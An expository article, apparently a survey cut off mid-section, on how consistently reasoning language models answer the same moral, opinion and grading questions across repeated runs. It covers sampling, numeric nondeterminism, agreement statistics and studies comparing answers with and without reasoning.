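# Run-to-run stability of reasoning models on moral, judgmental and unverifiable questions

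## What it means to ask a model the same question many times

Run-to-run stability is how far a language model's answers agree when it receives the same question more than once. Suppose a guest at a resort learns of unethical practices there and asks a model, "Should I expose them, yes or no?" The guest asks the question in ten new conversations, with identical wording each time, and gets eight yeses and two noes. The counts are illustrative, but the dilemma is one that Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) put to four leading models in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*.

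Each of the ten requests is a *run*, meaning a single request made in a new conversation with the same model, prompt and settings. If the guest asked again in the same conversation, the earlier answer would be part of the new prompt, and the model's second answer would partly be a reply to its first. Most people ask only once, so they never see the spread of answers, and a guest who gets a "no" can't tell that "yes" was much more likely.

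### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's score and T is the *temperature*, a number that the operator chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This drawing is *sampling*.

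Suppose the model answers the guest in a single word, and at T = 1 "yes" has probability 0.8 and "no" has 0.2, or odds of 4 to 1. Lowering T to 0.5 squares those odds to 16 to 1, which raises the probability of "yes" to 0.94. Raising T to 2 instead takes their square root, 2 to 1, which lowers the probability to 0.67. As T approaches 0, the probability of "yes" approaches 1, so ten runs would all give "yes". The underlying scores are the same at every temperature. Ten matching answers at temperature 0 therefore show which answer has the higher score, but not by how much.

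Longer answers leave more room for random variation. Each sampled token constrains the ones after it, so a different token early on can change the rest of the answer. The philosophical paper *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) emphasizes that at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, and nothing in the context explains the difference.

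A model's responses to the same question can vary slightly even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at that setting as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. The root cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits of a number, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post of September 2025, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

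Sources disagree about why the order of additions changes from one run to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the way a graphics processor schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines finds that explanation incomplete, because a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice will normally return exactly the same output. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the batch's size, which varies with how busy the service is. In a test reported in the Thinking Machines post, the open model Qwen3-235B received "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers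 used routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Eighty differently worded responses can all give the same verdict, but rounding can change a yes-or-no verdict itself when the two answers are close in probability. Yuan and colleagues show two runs diverging at a word where "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one hardware configuration and trailed it by a hundredth of a percentage point on another. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the same kind of noise in four small open models and found it significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. Hardware differences are therefore more likely to change the answer to a finely balanced dilemma than to a lopsided one.

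A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the *reasoning trace*, before its final answer. The model samples the trace token by token, as it does the answer, so two runs may reach their verdicts by different arguments, which could narrow or widen the spread of verdicts. *Reasoning effort* is the setting that controls how much the model reasons. According to OpenAI's developer guide as of late 2026, the levels run from "none" to "max", and a trace can be a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, none of which developers can read. A *direct answer* is one given with no trace, or with reasoning effort at the lowest available level.

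Experimenters are losing two of the controls they most want: the ability to turn reasoning off and the ability to set the temperature. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none", and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 describes reasoning as always on. Experiments on these models can therefore only compare more reasoning with less, not reasoning with none. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gives GPT-5's lack of a temperature setting as a reason to run the model repeatedly. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, software that routes requests to many companies' models, GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting while reasoning is on, and LiteLLM lists Claude Fable 5.1 as accepting only the default. Researchers who study such models cannot lower the temperature to reduce randomness, so they can only repeat the question and count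 the answers.

### Questions without an answer key

An *unverifiable question* has no agreed answer key and no agreed procedure for checking an answer. Moral verdicts are the standard case. Tennant and colleagues use moral reasoning as their example of "non-verifiable" reasoning, and chose dilemmas that set two values against each other, so that reasonable people could disagree about what to do. Questions of opinion and philosophy also count, such as whether voting should be compulsory or whether numbers exist.

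Gradings are the third kind, and only some of them can be checked. A *grader* is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gave graders two tasks. The first was to say whether a summary was faithful to its article. In the paper's example, the article reports a white humpback whale swimming up Australia's east coast, but the summary describes a whale captured off the Western Isles, an error anyone can find by comparing the two. The second was to score summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and fluency, for which there is no answer key. Researchers usually use human scores instead, but human graders also disagree with one another.

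The missing key costs more than it might seem. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeats multiple-choice questions, where it is trivial to see both whether two answers match and whether either is right. For a numerical mark with a true value t, the two checks correspond to two parts of the error:

average squared error = (average mark − t)² + variance of the marks

Repeated runs let us estimate the variance, but we can't calculate the other term without t. A grader that gives every essay a 7 every time has zero variance, even if many of those grades are wrong.

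We can learn slightly more from repeating a yes-or-no question, but only if we assume it has exactly one right answer. If the guest's question does, an eight-to-two split means that either two or eight of the runs were wrong. Ten identical answers could still all be wrong. If the dilemma has two defensible answers, a split doesn't show that any run was wrong. Tennant and colleagues therefore score whether verdicts stay consistent and don't judge which verdict is correct.

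### Four kinds of stability

Psychologists have long distinguished *reliability*, whether a measurement repeats, from *validity*, whether it captures what it is meant to capture. The forms of reliability listed in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) include test-retest consistency (the same result from the same test on another occasion) and parallel-forms equivalence (the same result from differently worded versions of the test). Run-to-run stability is a kind of test-retest consistency, because the prompt is identical in every run, down to the punctuation.

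Stability under rewording or reordering is called parallel-forms stability, and a model can have it without run-to-run stability, or the reverse. Lin cites research in which models' moral judgments changed when the label "Case 1" was replaced with "(A)". In principle, a model could answer yes in ten out of ten runs with one label and no in ten out of ten with the other, and still be perfectly stable from run to run. A *presentation flip*, in which the verdict changes when the same options appear in a different order, is a failure of parallel-forms stability.

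Stability under pressure from a user is different again, because the prompt now contains something new. Tennant and colleagues had a simulated user say "I think I should" or "I think I should not" before the discussion continued. This tells the model about the user but nothing about the resort, so they count a shift towards the user's view as a fault. Other additions ought to change the verdict. In their own example, a promise to meet a friend for coffee is normally binding, but not after you learn that your child has had a medical emergency. Testing this kind of stability therefore requires deciding first which additions are relevant, which isn't necessary when the runs are identical.

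Run-to-run stability can also be confused with agreement between different models. Two models can each give the same answer in all ten runs and contradict each other, or each vary between runs and still give the same answer most often.

These kinds are easy to mix up. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separates four similar layers for graders: instability within one grader, systematic bias such as favouring whichever response comes first, sensitivity to prompt wording and temperature, and disagreement between graders. Yet its main experiment shuffled the order of the two responses from trial to trial, so the figure meant to isolate instability within the grader can also include flips caused by the change in order.

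The opposite mistake is to attribute variation to a change in the prompt when it would have occurred anyway. The *noise floor* is the disagreement between runs when nothing else changes, and any other effect has to exceed it. Tennant and colleagues report that order changed between 13% and 22% of verdicts, depending on the model. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed to limit randomness, which probably makes the noise floor low, but they don't know how low because they couldn't afford to repeat the conversations with other seeds.

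### Measuring agreement

For a single question, let N be the number of runs and n_c the number that gave answer c. The *modal share* is the fraction that gave the most common answer, and the *flip rate* is the rest:

modal share = max(n_c) / N

flip rate = 1 − max(n_c) / N

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of all possible pairs of runs in which the two answers match:

pairwise agreement = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

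*Entropy*, which Yagubyan reports alongside the flip rate, measures how widely the answers scatter. With p_c = n_c / N,

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

in bits. It is 0 when all runs agree, 1 when two answers split evenly, and 1.58 when three do.

For the guest's ten answers the modal share is 0.80 and the flip rate 0.20. Ten runs make 45 pairs. The eight yeses form 28 matching pairs and the two noes form one, so pairwise agreement is 29/45, or 0.64. Entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. Other splits of ten runs give:

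| Answers in ten runs | Modal share | Flip rate | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 8 yes, 1 no, 1 "it depends" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

A flip rate of 0.20 means that a run has a 20% chance of departing from the majority verdict. Yagubyan at one point reads it as the chance that asking again would change the answer, but that chance is one minus the pairwise agreement, here 0.36. This is also the noise floor for the question. If an experimenter asked it once in each of two orders, the verdicts would differ about 36% of the time even if order had no effect.

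Ten runs is also a small sample. A split of eight to two is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a long-run share of yeses anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.94, and a model whose true share is 0.8 will produce ten yeses in a row about one time in nine. Small samples also lower the average flip rate. For a fair coin, it is 0.25 over three tosses and 0.38 over ten, and it approaches 0.50 as the number of tosses grows. Haldar and Hockenmaier used three runs and Yagubyan used fifty, so raw flip rates from two such designs would not be comparable. Pairwise agreement, by contrast, averages 0.50 for a fair coin regardless of the number of tosses.

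All these measures describe one question at a time. Across a set of questions another worry arises, that answers may match simply because one answer is so common. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

When every question has the same number of runs and the answers are plain categories, Dₒ is the share of mismatched pairs among runs of the same question, and Dₑ is the share of mismatched pairs among all answers pooled across questions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Haldar and Hockenmaier give 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. For marks on a scale, a version of alpha counts a gap of three points as a worse mismatch than a gap of one. Alpha is useless for a single question, because the pool then contains only that question's answers and any split among them gives exactly 0.

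Raw agreement can be high even when alpha is near zero. For example, a model might answer twenty moral questions ten times each, always saying yes on ten of them and saying yes nine times and no once on each of the others. Average pairwise agreement is 0.90 and the average flip rate is only 0.05, which looks very stable. But 95% of all the answers are yes, and Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate that at this proportion two raters would agree by chance 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The observed 90% is slightly worse than chance, and alpha is −0.05. If the totals stayed at 190 yeses and 10 noes but all ten noes fell on a single question, agreement would be perfect and alpha would be 1.

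Both numbers are correct. The model in the first version rarely changes its answer, so the guest who wants to know whether asking again would bring different advice can use the raw agreement. Alpha is low because the rare noes are scattered across the questions, so a researcher who wants to know which dilemmas the model treats differently learns almost nothing from the answers. In many sets of moral questions, nearly all the answers fall on one side, so a study that reports only one of the two figures can mislead in either direction.

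For numerical marks the usual counterpart is the *intraclass correlation*. Yagubyan uses a form known as ICC(2,1), which treats each run as though it were a separate human marker:

ICC = V(works) / [V(works) + V(runs) + V(residual)]

V(works) is the variance due to real differences between the pieces of work, V(runs) is the variance due to some runs being harsher overall than others, and V(residual) is the remaining variance. With independent runs, V(runs) should be close to zero, since there is no reason for any one run to be harsher than the rest. By convention, an ICC below 0.60 counts as poor to moderate. Like alpha, the ICC depends on the material as well as the grader. If essays differ in quality with a variance of 4 and repeated marks on the same essay have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.80. If the same grader, with the same scatter, marks essays whose quality has a variance of only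 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.20.

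## How reasoning could narrow or widen the spread of answers

When the resort guest asks for a direct answer, chance affects the verdict mainly at one word, "yes" or "no". If the model reasons first, chance can also affect every token before that word. This could narrow or widen the spread of verdicts. The runs could also disagree just as often as before, but with each answer sounding more confident.

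### Summing over traces

Let x be the question, z a reasoning trace and y the final answer. In the notation of *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), the chance of an answer is

P(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes trace z, and π(y | x, z) is the probability of answer y once it has written that trace. The sum covers every trace the model could write, which is too many to list. Repeated runs can estimate the sum because each run draws one trace and then one answer.

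When a model answers directly, the probability of an answer y is π(y | x), with no sum over reasoning traces. This need not equal the probability of y after reasoning, so a model could lean towards "yes" when it answers directly and towards "no" after reasoning.

Suppose the guest's question produces only two kinds of trace, equally often. One kind focuses on the people the resort is harming, and "yes" follows it 90% of the time. The other focuses on how little the guest can prove, and "yes" follows it 50% of the time. The overall chance of "yes" is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

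### Variation within traces and between them

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the verdict across runs is p(1 − p), where p is the overall chance of "yes". The law of total variance splits this into two parts. Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, a paper on training models to reason about images, apply the law to whether an answer is correct, but it holds for any yes-or-no outcome:

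p(1 − p) = E_z[p_z(1 − p_z)] + Var_z[p_z]

where p_z is the chance of "yes" after trace z. The first term on the right is the variation within traces, or how much the verdict would still vary if the model kept its trace and drew only the answer again. The second is the variation between traces, which arises because different traces favour different answers.

In the two-trace example, the within-trace part is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The two traces' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5, each differ from the overall 0.7 by 0.2, so the between-trace part is 0.2² = 0.04. The two parts add up to 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3.

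Two runs agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which depends only on the total variance, p(1 − p). Agreement stays the same if variance shifts between the within-trace and between-trace terms, so measuring only the within-trace term isn't enough to determine how often two runs will match.

### What reasoning could do to a 70/30 split

Take a model that says "yes" in 70% of direct answers. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

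| | Yes/no split | Variance of the verdict | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70/30 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Reasoning strengthens the majority | 95/5 | 0.0475 | 90.5% |
| Reasoning finds the other side equally strong | 50/50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Reasoning makes each trace certain | 70/30 | 0.21 | 58% |

Reasoning could move a split to 95% yes and 5% no if the noes given without reasoning came from a stock association, such as advice to stay out of other people's business, that the model usually drops after a few paragraphs of reasoning. A move to 5% yes and 95% no would be just as stable, since two runs would agree 90.5% of the time in either case, but most guests would get the opposite of the advice they would have got without reasoning.

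A move from 70/30 without reasoning to 50/50 with it makes the answers less stable, but it isn't obviously a failure. If the dilemma has two defensible answers, the original lean may only have come from answering without taking an objection into account.

In the last row, the model is certain to answer "yes" after 70% of traces and certain to answer "no" after the other 30%, so the within-trace variance is zero and all 0.21 lies between traces. A guest who asks once and gets "yes" reads a confident argument, with no sign that three guests in ten read an equally confident argument for "no". Researchers who run the question once could miss the split too. When the model answers directly, they can read the 70/30 split from the token probabilities in a single run, but after a trace that has already reached its conclusion, the probability of the matching answer is near 1.

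### How firmly a trace fixes the answer

There is fair evidence that a finished reasoning trace largely determines the answer sampled after it. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, on language-inference questions that people answer differently. They inserted one model's traces into another and recorded the second model's answers. Accuracy depended almost entirely on the trace. On one dataset, the source of the trace explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy, and the answering model explained 0.1%.

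Chen and colleagues also cut the traces into ten segments and collected an answer after each. On the same dataset, the trace's share of the variance was 18% after seven segments, 65% after nine and 99.5% after the last. They think this is because traces often end with an explicit conclusion. But how closely a model's whole distribution of answers, including the less favoured ones, matched the human distribution still depended mostly on the model. The experiment compares traces from different models, not repeated traces from one model, so it suggests that the within-trace term is small but doesn't measure it.

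Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, come closer to measuring how reasoning affects the spread of answers. They asked four graders, GPT-4o and three smaller open models, to judge responses either directly or after a brief explanation. None was a trained reasoning model. When the graders scored responses from 1 to 9, the researchers recorded the probability of every possible score. When GPT-4o scored single responses on one benchmark, the standard deviation of this distribution averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and about 0.3 with one. The spread also shrank in every other comparison they report for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

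They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting (telling a model to reason before it answers) can collapse the distribution of judgments, which is true of the distribution after a single explanation. But they generated the explanation greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, so each judgment followed one trace and the results leave out variation between traces. If other explanations would have led to other scores, the spread across runs could be as wide as it was without reasoning. The results are therefore consistent with a grader that has become more stable across runs or one that has only become more decisive after a given explanation.

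The lost spread was often useful. When Wang and colleagues used the average of the distribution as the grader's score on scoring tasks, direct judgments matched human preferences better than reasoned ones in 30 of 40 comparisons. If a grader gives one essay a 7 with probability 0.8 and an 8 with probability 0.2, and another essay a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, the most probable score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.2 and 7.4. An explanation that pushes both essays to a certain 7 erases this difference. Explanations generally helped when graders chose the better of two responses, though not for GPT-4o on one of the two benchmarks.

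A model's confidence in a single run is a doubtful guide to whether it would give the same answer again. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models become more confident when they reason first, and that the increase is larger when the answer is wrong. Trained reasoning models may do better. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that six such models expressed better-calibrated confidence than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. Both findings come from questions with answer keys. Moral dilemmas have none, so the nearest substitute for checking calibration is to compare a model's stated confidence with how often it gives its most common answer over many runs.

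### Where traces part ways

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, directly studied how traces from one model diverge. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, a job description and a résumé and asked whether to interview the candidate. They chose this model because its answers varied, and kept the eight prompts for which its answers were mixed over 100 runs. The average share of yeses was 46%, and two runs of the same prompt would agree about 55% of the time.

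To find out what tipped the decision, they generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé and restarted the model once from every sentence. A sentence's effect is the change in the rate of "yes" answers after the model writes it. Remarks that the candidate's earlier job was more senior made "no" more likely, because the model took the candidate to be overqualified. Remarks about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often had the same effect. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, even though 99% of the traces containing it ended in "no", because earlier sentences had already determined the answer. At least in this example, much of the variation between traces comes from what the model happens to mention.

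### A toy model of weighing considerations

If verdicts depend on which considerations come up, a longer trace might average out the luck. The following model is only an illustration, and language models need not work this way. Suppose a trace raises 11 independent considerations, each of which favours "yes" with probability q, and the verdict follows the majority:

P(yes) = Σ_{k=6}^{11} C(11, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹¹⁻ᵏ

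With q = 0.6, the verdict is "yes" about 75% of the time. Two runs agree 63% of the time, up from 52% for a verdict based on a single consideration. With 101 considerations, the verdict is "yes" about 98% of the time. This kind of reasoning can only amplify an existing lean, so if q is exactly 0.5, the verdict stays a coin flip however many considerations the trace includes.

This narrowing depends on the considerations being independent. If all 11 always point the same way, they count as only one, and "yes" stays at 60%. More realistically, the opening of a trace may set a frame that influences every later consideration. Suppose each consideration favours "yes" with probability 0.8 in half the traces and 0.4 in the other half, depending on the frame. The average is still 0.6, but the majority of 11 is "yes" 99% of the time in one frame and 25% in the other, or 62% overall. With 101 considerations,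 the two frames produce nearly certain and opposite verdicts, and the overall split is close to 50/50. Adding considerations therefore makes answers less consistent across runs in this case, although it makes them more consistent when the considerations are independent.

Openings do seem to have this influence, at least in mathematics. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 traces for each of 60 competition problems from two small reasoning models. When they stopped the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation after the first step of each trace and collected an answer, the correctness of that answer correlated at 0.60 with the correctness of the full trace's answer. Hard problems would produce some of this correlation, since both answers tend to be wrong. But the researchers also gave the models a first step that was sound except for a slightly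 altered answer, and accuracy fell from 95% to 28% in the DeepSeek model and from 71% to 37% in Qwen3-8B. A model can catch a mathematical error by checking its work. A one-sided opening to a moral argument contains no such error, so it may be even harder to recover from, though this experiment doesn't test that.

Evidence on the length of reasoning is also mixed. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than consistent mistakes. They collected at least 30 answers to each question in a set of hard science problems and split each question's answers at the median trace length. The answers with longer traces had a clearly higher variance share but about the same accuracy. Raising the reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered the variance share in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

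These results are compatible if an unusually long trace is a sign that the model is undecided, while a larger budget gives the model room to correct itself. Hägele and colleagues favour error correction as the explanation for the effect of budget, and argue that variance otherwise tends to accumulate along a trace. Their samples for each science question used different worked examples, so the variance they measured includes some sensitivity to the prompt. They also found that answers varied more on the open-ended safety questions where models reasoned longer, but those questions may have less settled answers.

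### Ethical frameworks within a trace

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) partly tested whether considerations are independent for moral questions. They told GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to reason through 1,200 scenarios in four steps each. Another model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks: one based on duties, one on consequences, one on character and two on agreements between people. The framework with the most points counted as dominant.

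The dominant framework changed between 55.4% and 57.7% of consecutive steps, depending on the model, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of traces kept the same one throughout. This is less switching than we would expect if the steps were independent. If the framework at each step were chosen at random from five equally likely ones, 80% of consecutive steps would differ and under 1% of traces would never switch. Even with three frameworks, the figures would be 67% and 4%. So frameworks carry over from step to step, although some of the carry-over must come from the scenarios, since a question about duties invites talk of duties at every step.

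The switches are often slight. The dominant framework averaged only 36 of the 100 points, and an even split would give each framework 20. Some switches may also come from the prompt, which told models to consider multiple perspectives at the third step, where all three leaned towards consequences. A switch also does not imply a different verdict. In the paper's example, a doctor could prevent harm by breaking a confidence. One model reasons from consequences throughout and another moves from duty to character to costs and benefits, but both conclude that disclosure is justified.

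In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, Huang and colleagues forced the models to use a single framework. With a structured prompt, this lowered accuracy, measured against the benchmarks' own labels, from 60.8% to 53.4%. The fall fits the toy model, in which considerations that all point the same way are worth little more than one. But when models answered in free form, accuracy was 53.8% with a free choice of framework and 54.0% with a forced one, which the toy model doesn't explain. These figures also don't measure stability, since a model confined to one framework could become less accurate and more repeatable at the same time.

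Huang and colleagues analysed one trace per scenario from each model, so their switching rates measure changes within a trace, not disagreement between runs. A direct test would draw perhaps twenty traces for each dilemma and ten verdicts from each trace. The spread of verdicts from the same trace would give the within-trace variance, and the spread of the traces' average verdicts, corrected for sampling noise, would give the between-trace variance.

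## The same model with and without reasoning

Researchers can ask one model the same questions several times with reasoning and several times without, then compare how much the answers vary. This is simpler than drawing twenty traces per dilemma. Using one model matters because two models differ in much more than reasoning. For example, GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers to a trolley problem than the reasoning model o1-mini, but *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI’s Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) traced the gap to refusals triggered by the wording of the prompt.

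Researchers have compared the same model with and without reasoning in two ways. Some tell an ordinary model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and others switch a reasoning model's built-in reasoning on and off.

### Opinions with and without prompted reasoning

*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025), published in May by a team at IBM, is the broadest comparison of the prompted kind. It put 401 questions to ten models, on 20 topics ranging from abortion, immigration and free speech to careers and sport. Each question had five ordered options, for example from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and a sixth for refusing to answer.

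Every model answered each question five times under each of three prompts. The direct prompt required a single letter with no explanation. The reasoning prompt required a written analysis before the answer. The self-reflection prompt included the model's own earlier response and a request to reconsider it. The team left the temperature at each model's default, since most users get that setting.

To score stability, they gave the five options the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and compared every pair of runs. With k valid answers p₁ to p_k, the reliability of a question is

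r = 1 − [1 / C(k, 2)] Σ_{i<j} |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2

where C(k, 2) is the number of pairs, which is ten for five runs. A refusal gets the imaginary value 0.5i, which puts it half a unit from "neutral" and about 1.1 units from either end of the scale. A model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers therefore loses reliability.

Neighbouring options are 0.5 apart, so two runs differ on average by 4 × (1 − r) steps of the scale. If four runs say "agree" and the fifth says "neutral", r is 0.90 and the average gap is 0.4 of a step. A model that picked among the five options at random would have an average r of 0.60, so values of 0.90 or more are less impressive than they look.

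| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Self-reflection | Average gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.44 → 0.40 → 0.52 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.36 → 0.40 → 0.36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.32 → 0.40 → 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.32 → 0.40 → 0.44 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.44 → 0.56 → 0.56 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.36 → 0.52 → 0.52 |
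| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.44 → 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.04 → 0.16 → 0.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.28 → 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.20 → 0.32 → 0.44 |

Nine of the ten models were slightly less reliable when they reasoned. For GPT-4o, the average gap between two runs grew by less than a tenth of a step. If all its disagreements were one step wide, two runs would differ on 32% of questions when it answered directly and on 40% when it reasoned. The proportional change was larger for Llama 3.3 70B because its direct answers hardly varied. Llama had also generated the questions, which may have helped keep those answers consistent.

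Kour and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, and a change of 0.01 or 0.02 in one model could be chance. The shared direction is better evidence of a real decline. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least nine of ten would fall only about 1% of the time. The models aren't ten independent tests, since they answered the same questions and some come from the same company, but I would still be surprised if the decline were only chance.

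### Why the opinions became less stable

Kour and colleagues suggest two likely causes. Reasoning may bring out conflicts that unsettle the answer, or it may take a different path each time. They tested neither explanation, but they ruled out two artefacts by checking that invalid answers and refusals did not consistently rise.

A *fall* in refusals could also lower reliability, because five refusals out of five count as perfect reliability, whereas answers can differ between runs. The two GPT models refused most often when they answered directly and much less often when they reasoned, so part of their decline in reliability may come from answering more often.

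One published example fits the idea of varying paths. Asked how concerned "you" are that AI systems might use your personal data, Llama 3.3 70B first chose "extremely concerned", reasoning from a human's standpoint. On reflection it chose "not at all concerned", reasoning that a program has no personal data. Reading "you" differently moved its answer across the entire scale. If the model takes "you" to mean a person in some runs and itself in others, the same prompt could produce answers at opposite ends of the scale. Such large reversals were uncommon. Self-reflection moved an answer by about half the scale or more in almost no cases for GPT-4o and in 8% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B.

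The self-reflection scores also need to be interpreted separately, because each run's second prompt contained that run's own first answer, so the prompts were not identical. These scores describe the stability of the whole two-stage procedure.

The larger limitation is that most of these were ordinary models instructed to reason, and newer models have since replaced them. The prompt gave two worked examples of reasoning, the longer of which was only two sentences. A model trained to reason may write thousands of tokens and check its own conclusions, so Kour and colleagues' results provide little evidence about whether it would be more stable or less.

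### Switching a built-in mode on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models of that newer kind. In April 2026, Madur, an independent researcher, gave each model 100 moral scenarios and changed only the setting that controls reasoning. The scenarios included trolley problems, harmless taboos, policy questions such as predictive policing, and sets of near-identical cases that varied the wording or a person's background. Each model answered each scenario three times in each mode. Each time, it gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose one of six labels for the ethical framework behind it, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological".

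In each *configuration* (one model in one mode), the verdict differed across the three runs on only 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the framework on 4 to 22. Madur gives these ranges for all ten configurations together, not for each mode, so the paper doesn't show whether reasoning made the verdicts more or less stable. The 2,963 usable responses, which Madur says were released with the paper, would be enough to work it out.

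What Madur does report is how often the majority verdict of three runs changed when the mode changed:

| Model | Reasoning tokens per call | Temperature | Verdicts changed | Frameworks changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | default | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | default | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 0 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 0 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 0 | 9% | 15% |

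The reasoning conditions differed greatly between these models. Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens of reasoning, a sentence or two, so its 1% is mostly evidence that reasoning this short changes little. Qwen wrote 80 times as much. Gemini's reasoning could not be turned off completely, so its comparison is between minimal and low effort.

At temperature 0, three reasoning runs will mostly follow the same trace. This hides the variation between traces, which is likely to cause most of the disagreement among reasoning runs. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen might look much less stable at the temperatures people normally use. A changed verdict is also hard to interpret at temperature 0, because a tiny shift in probability, say from 51% yes to 49%, would reverse every run.

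Madur also measured whether the five models agreed with one another. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement was about the same in both modes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. On 79 scenarios, all five models gave the same majority verdict without reasoning. The other 21 included pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley, consensual cannibalism and the desecration of a flag. On these disputed scenarios, alpha rose from 0.08 without reasoning to 0.23 with it, but the 95% interval for the difference (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero. Of the ten pairs of models, an average of 5.4 agreed without reasoning and 6.7 with it. Madur notes that this increase (p = 0.026) would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

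Another reason for caution is that Madur picked the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them without reasoning. In some of them, a model that usually gives one verdict will have happened to give the other in its three runs, and on a repeat it would tend to return to its usual verdict. Agreement on the 21 would then rise even without reasoning. The other 79 scenarios were picked because the models were unanimous, so agreement on them could only stay the same or fall, and four did lose their unanimity with reasoning. A second set of runs without reasoning, scored on the same 21 and 79 scenarios, would show how much of the change comes from the selection.

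### The noise floor for a change of mode

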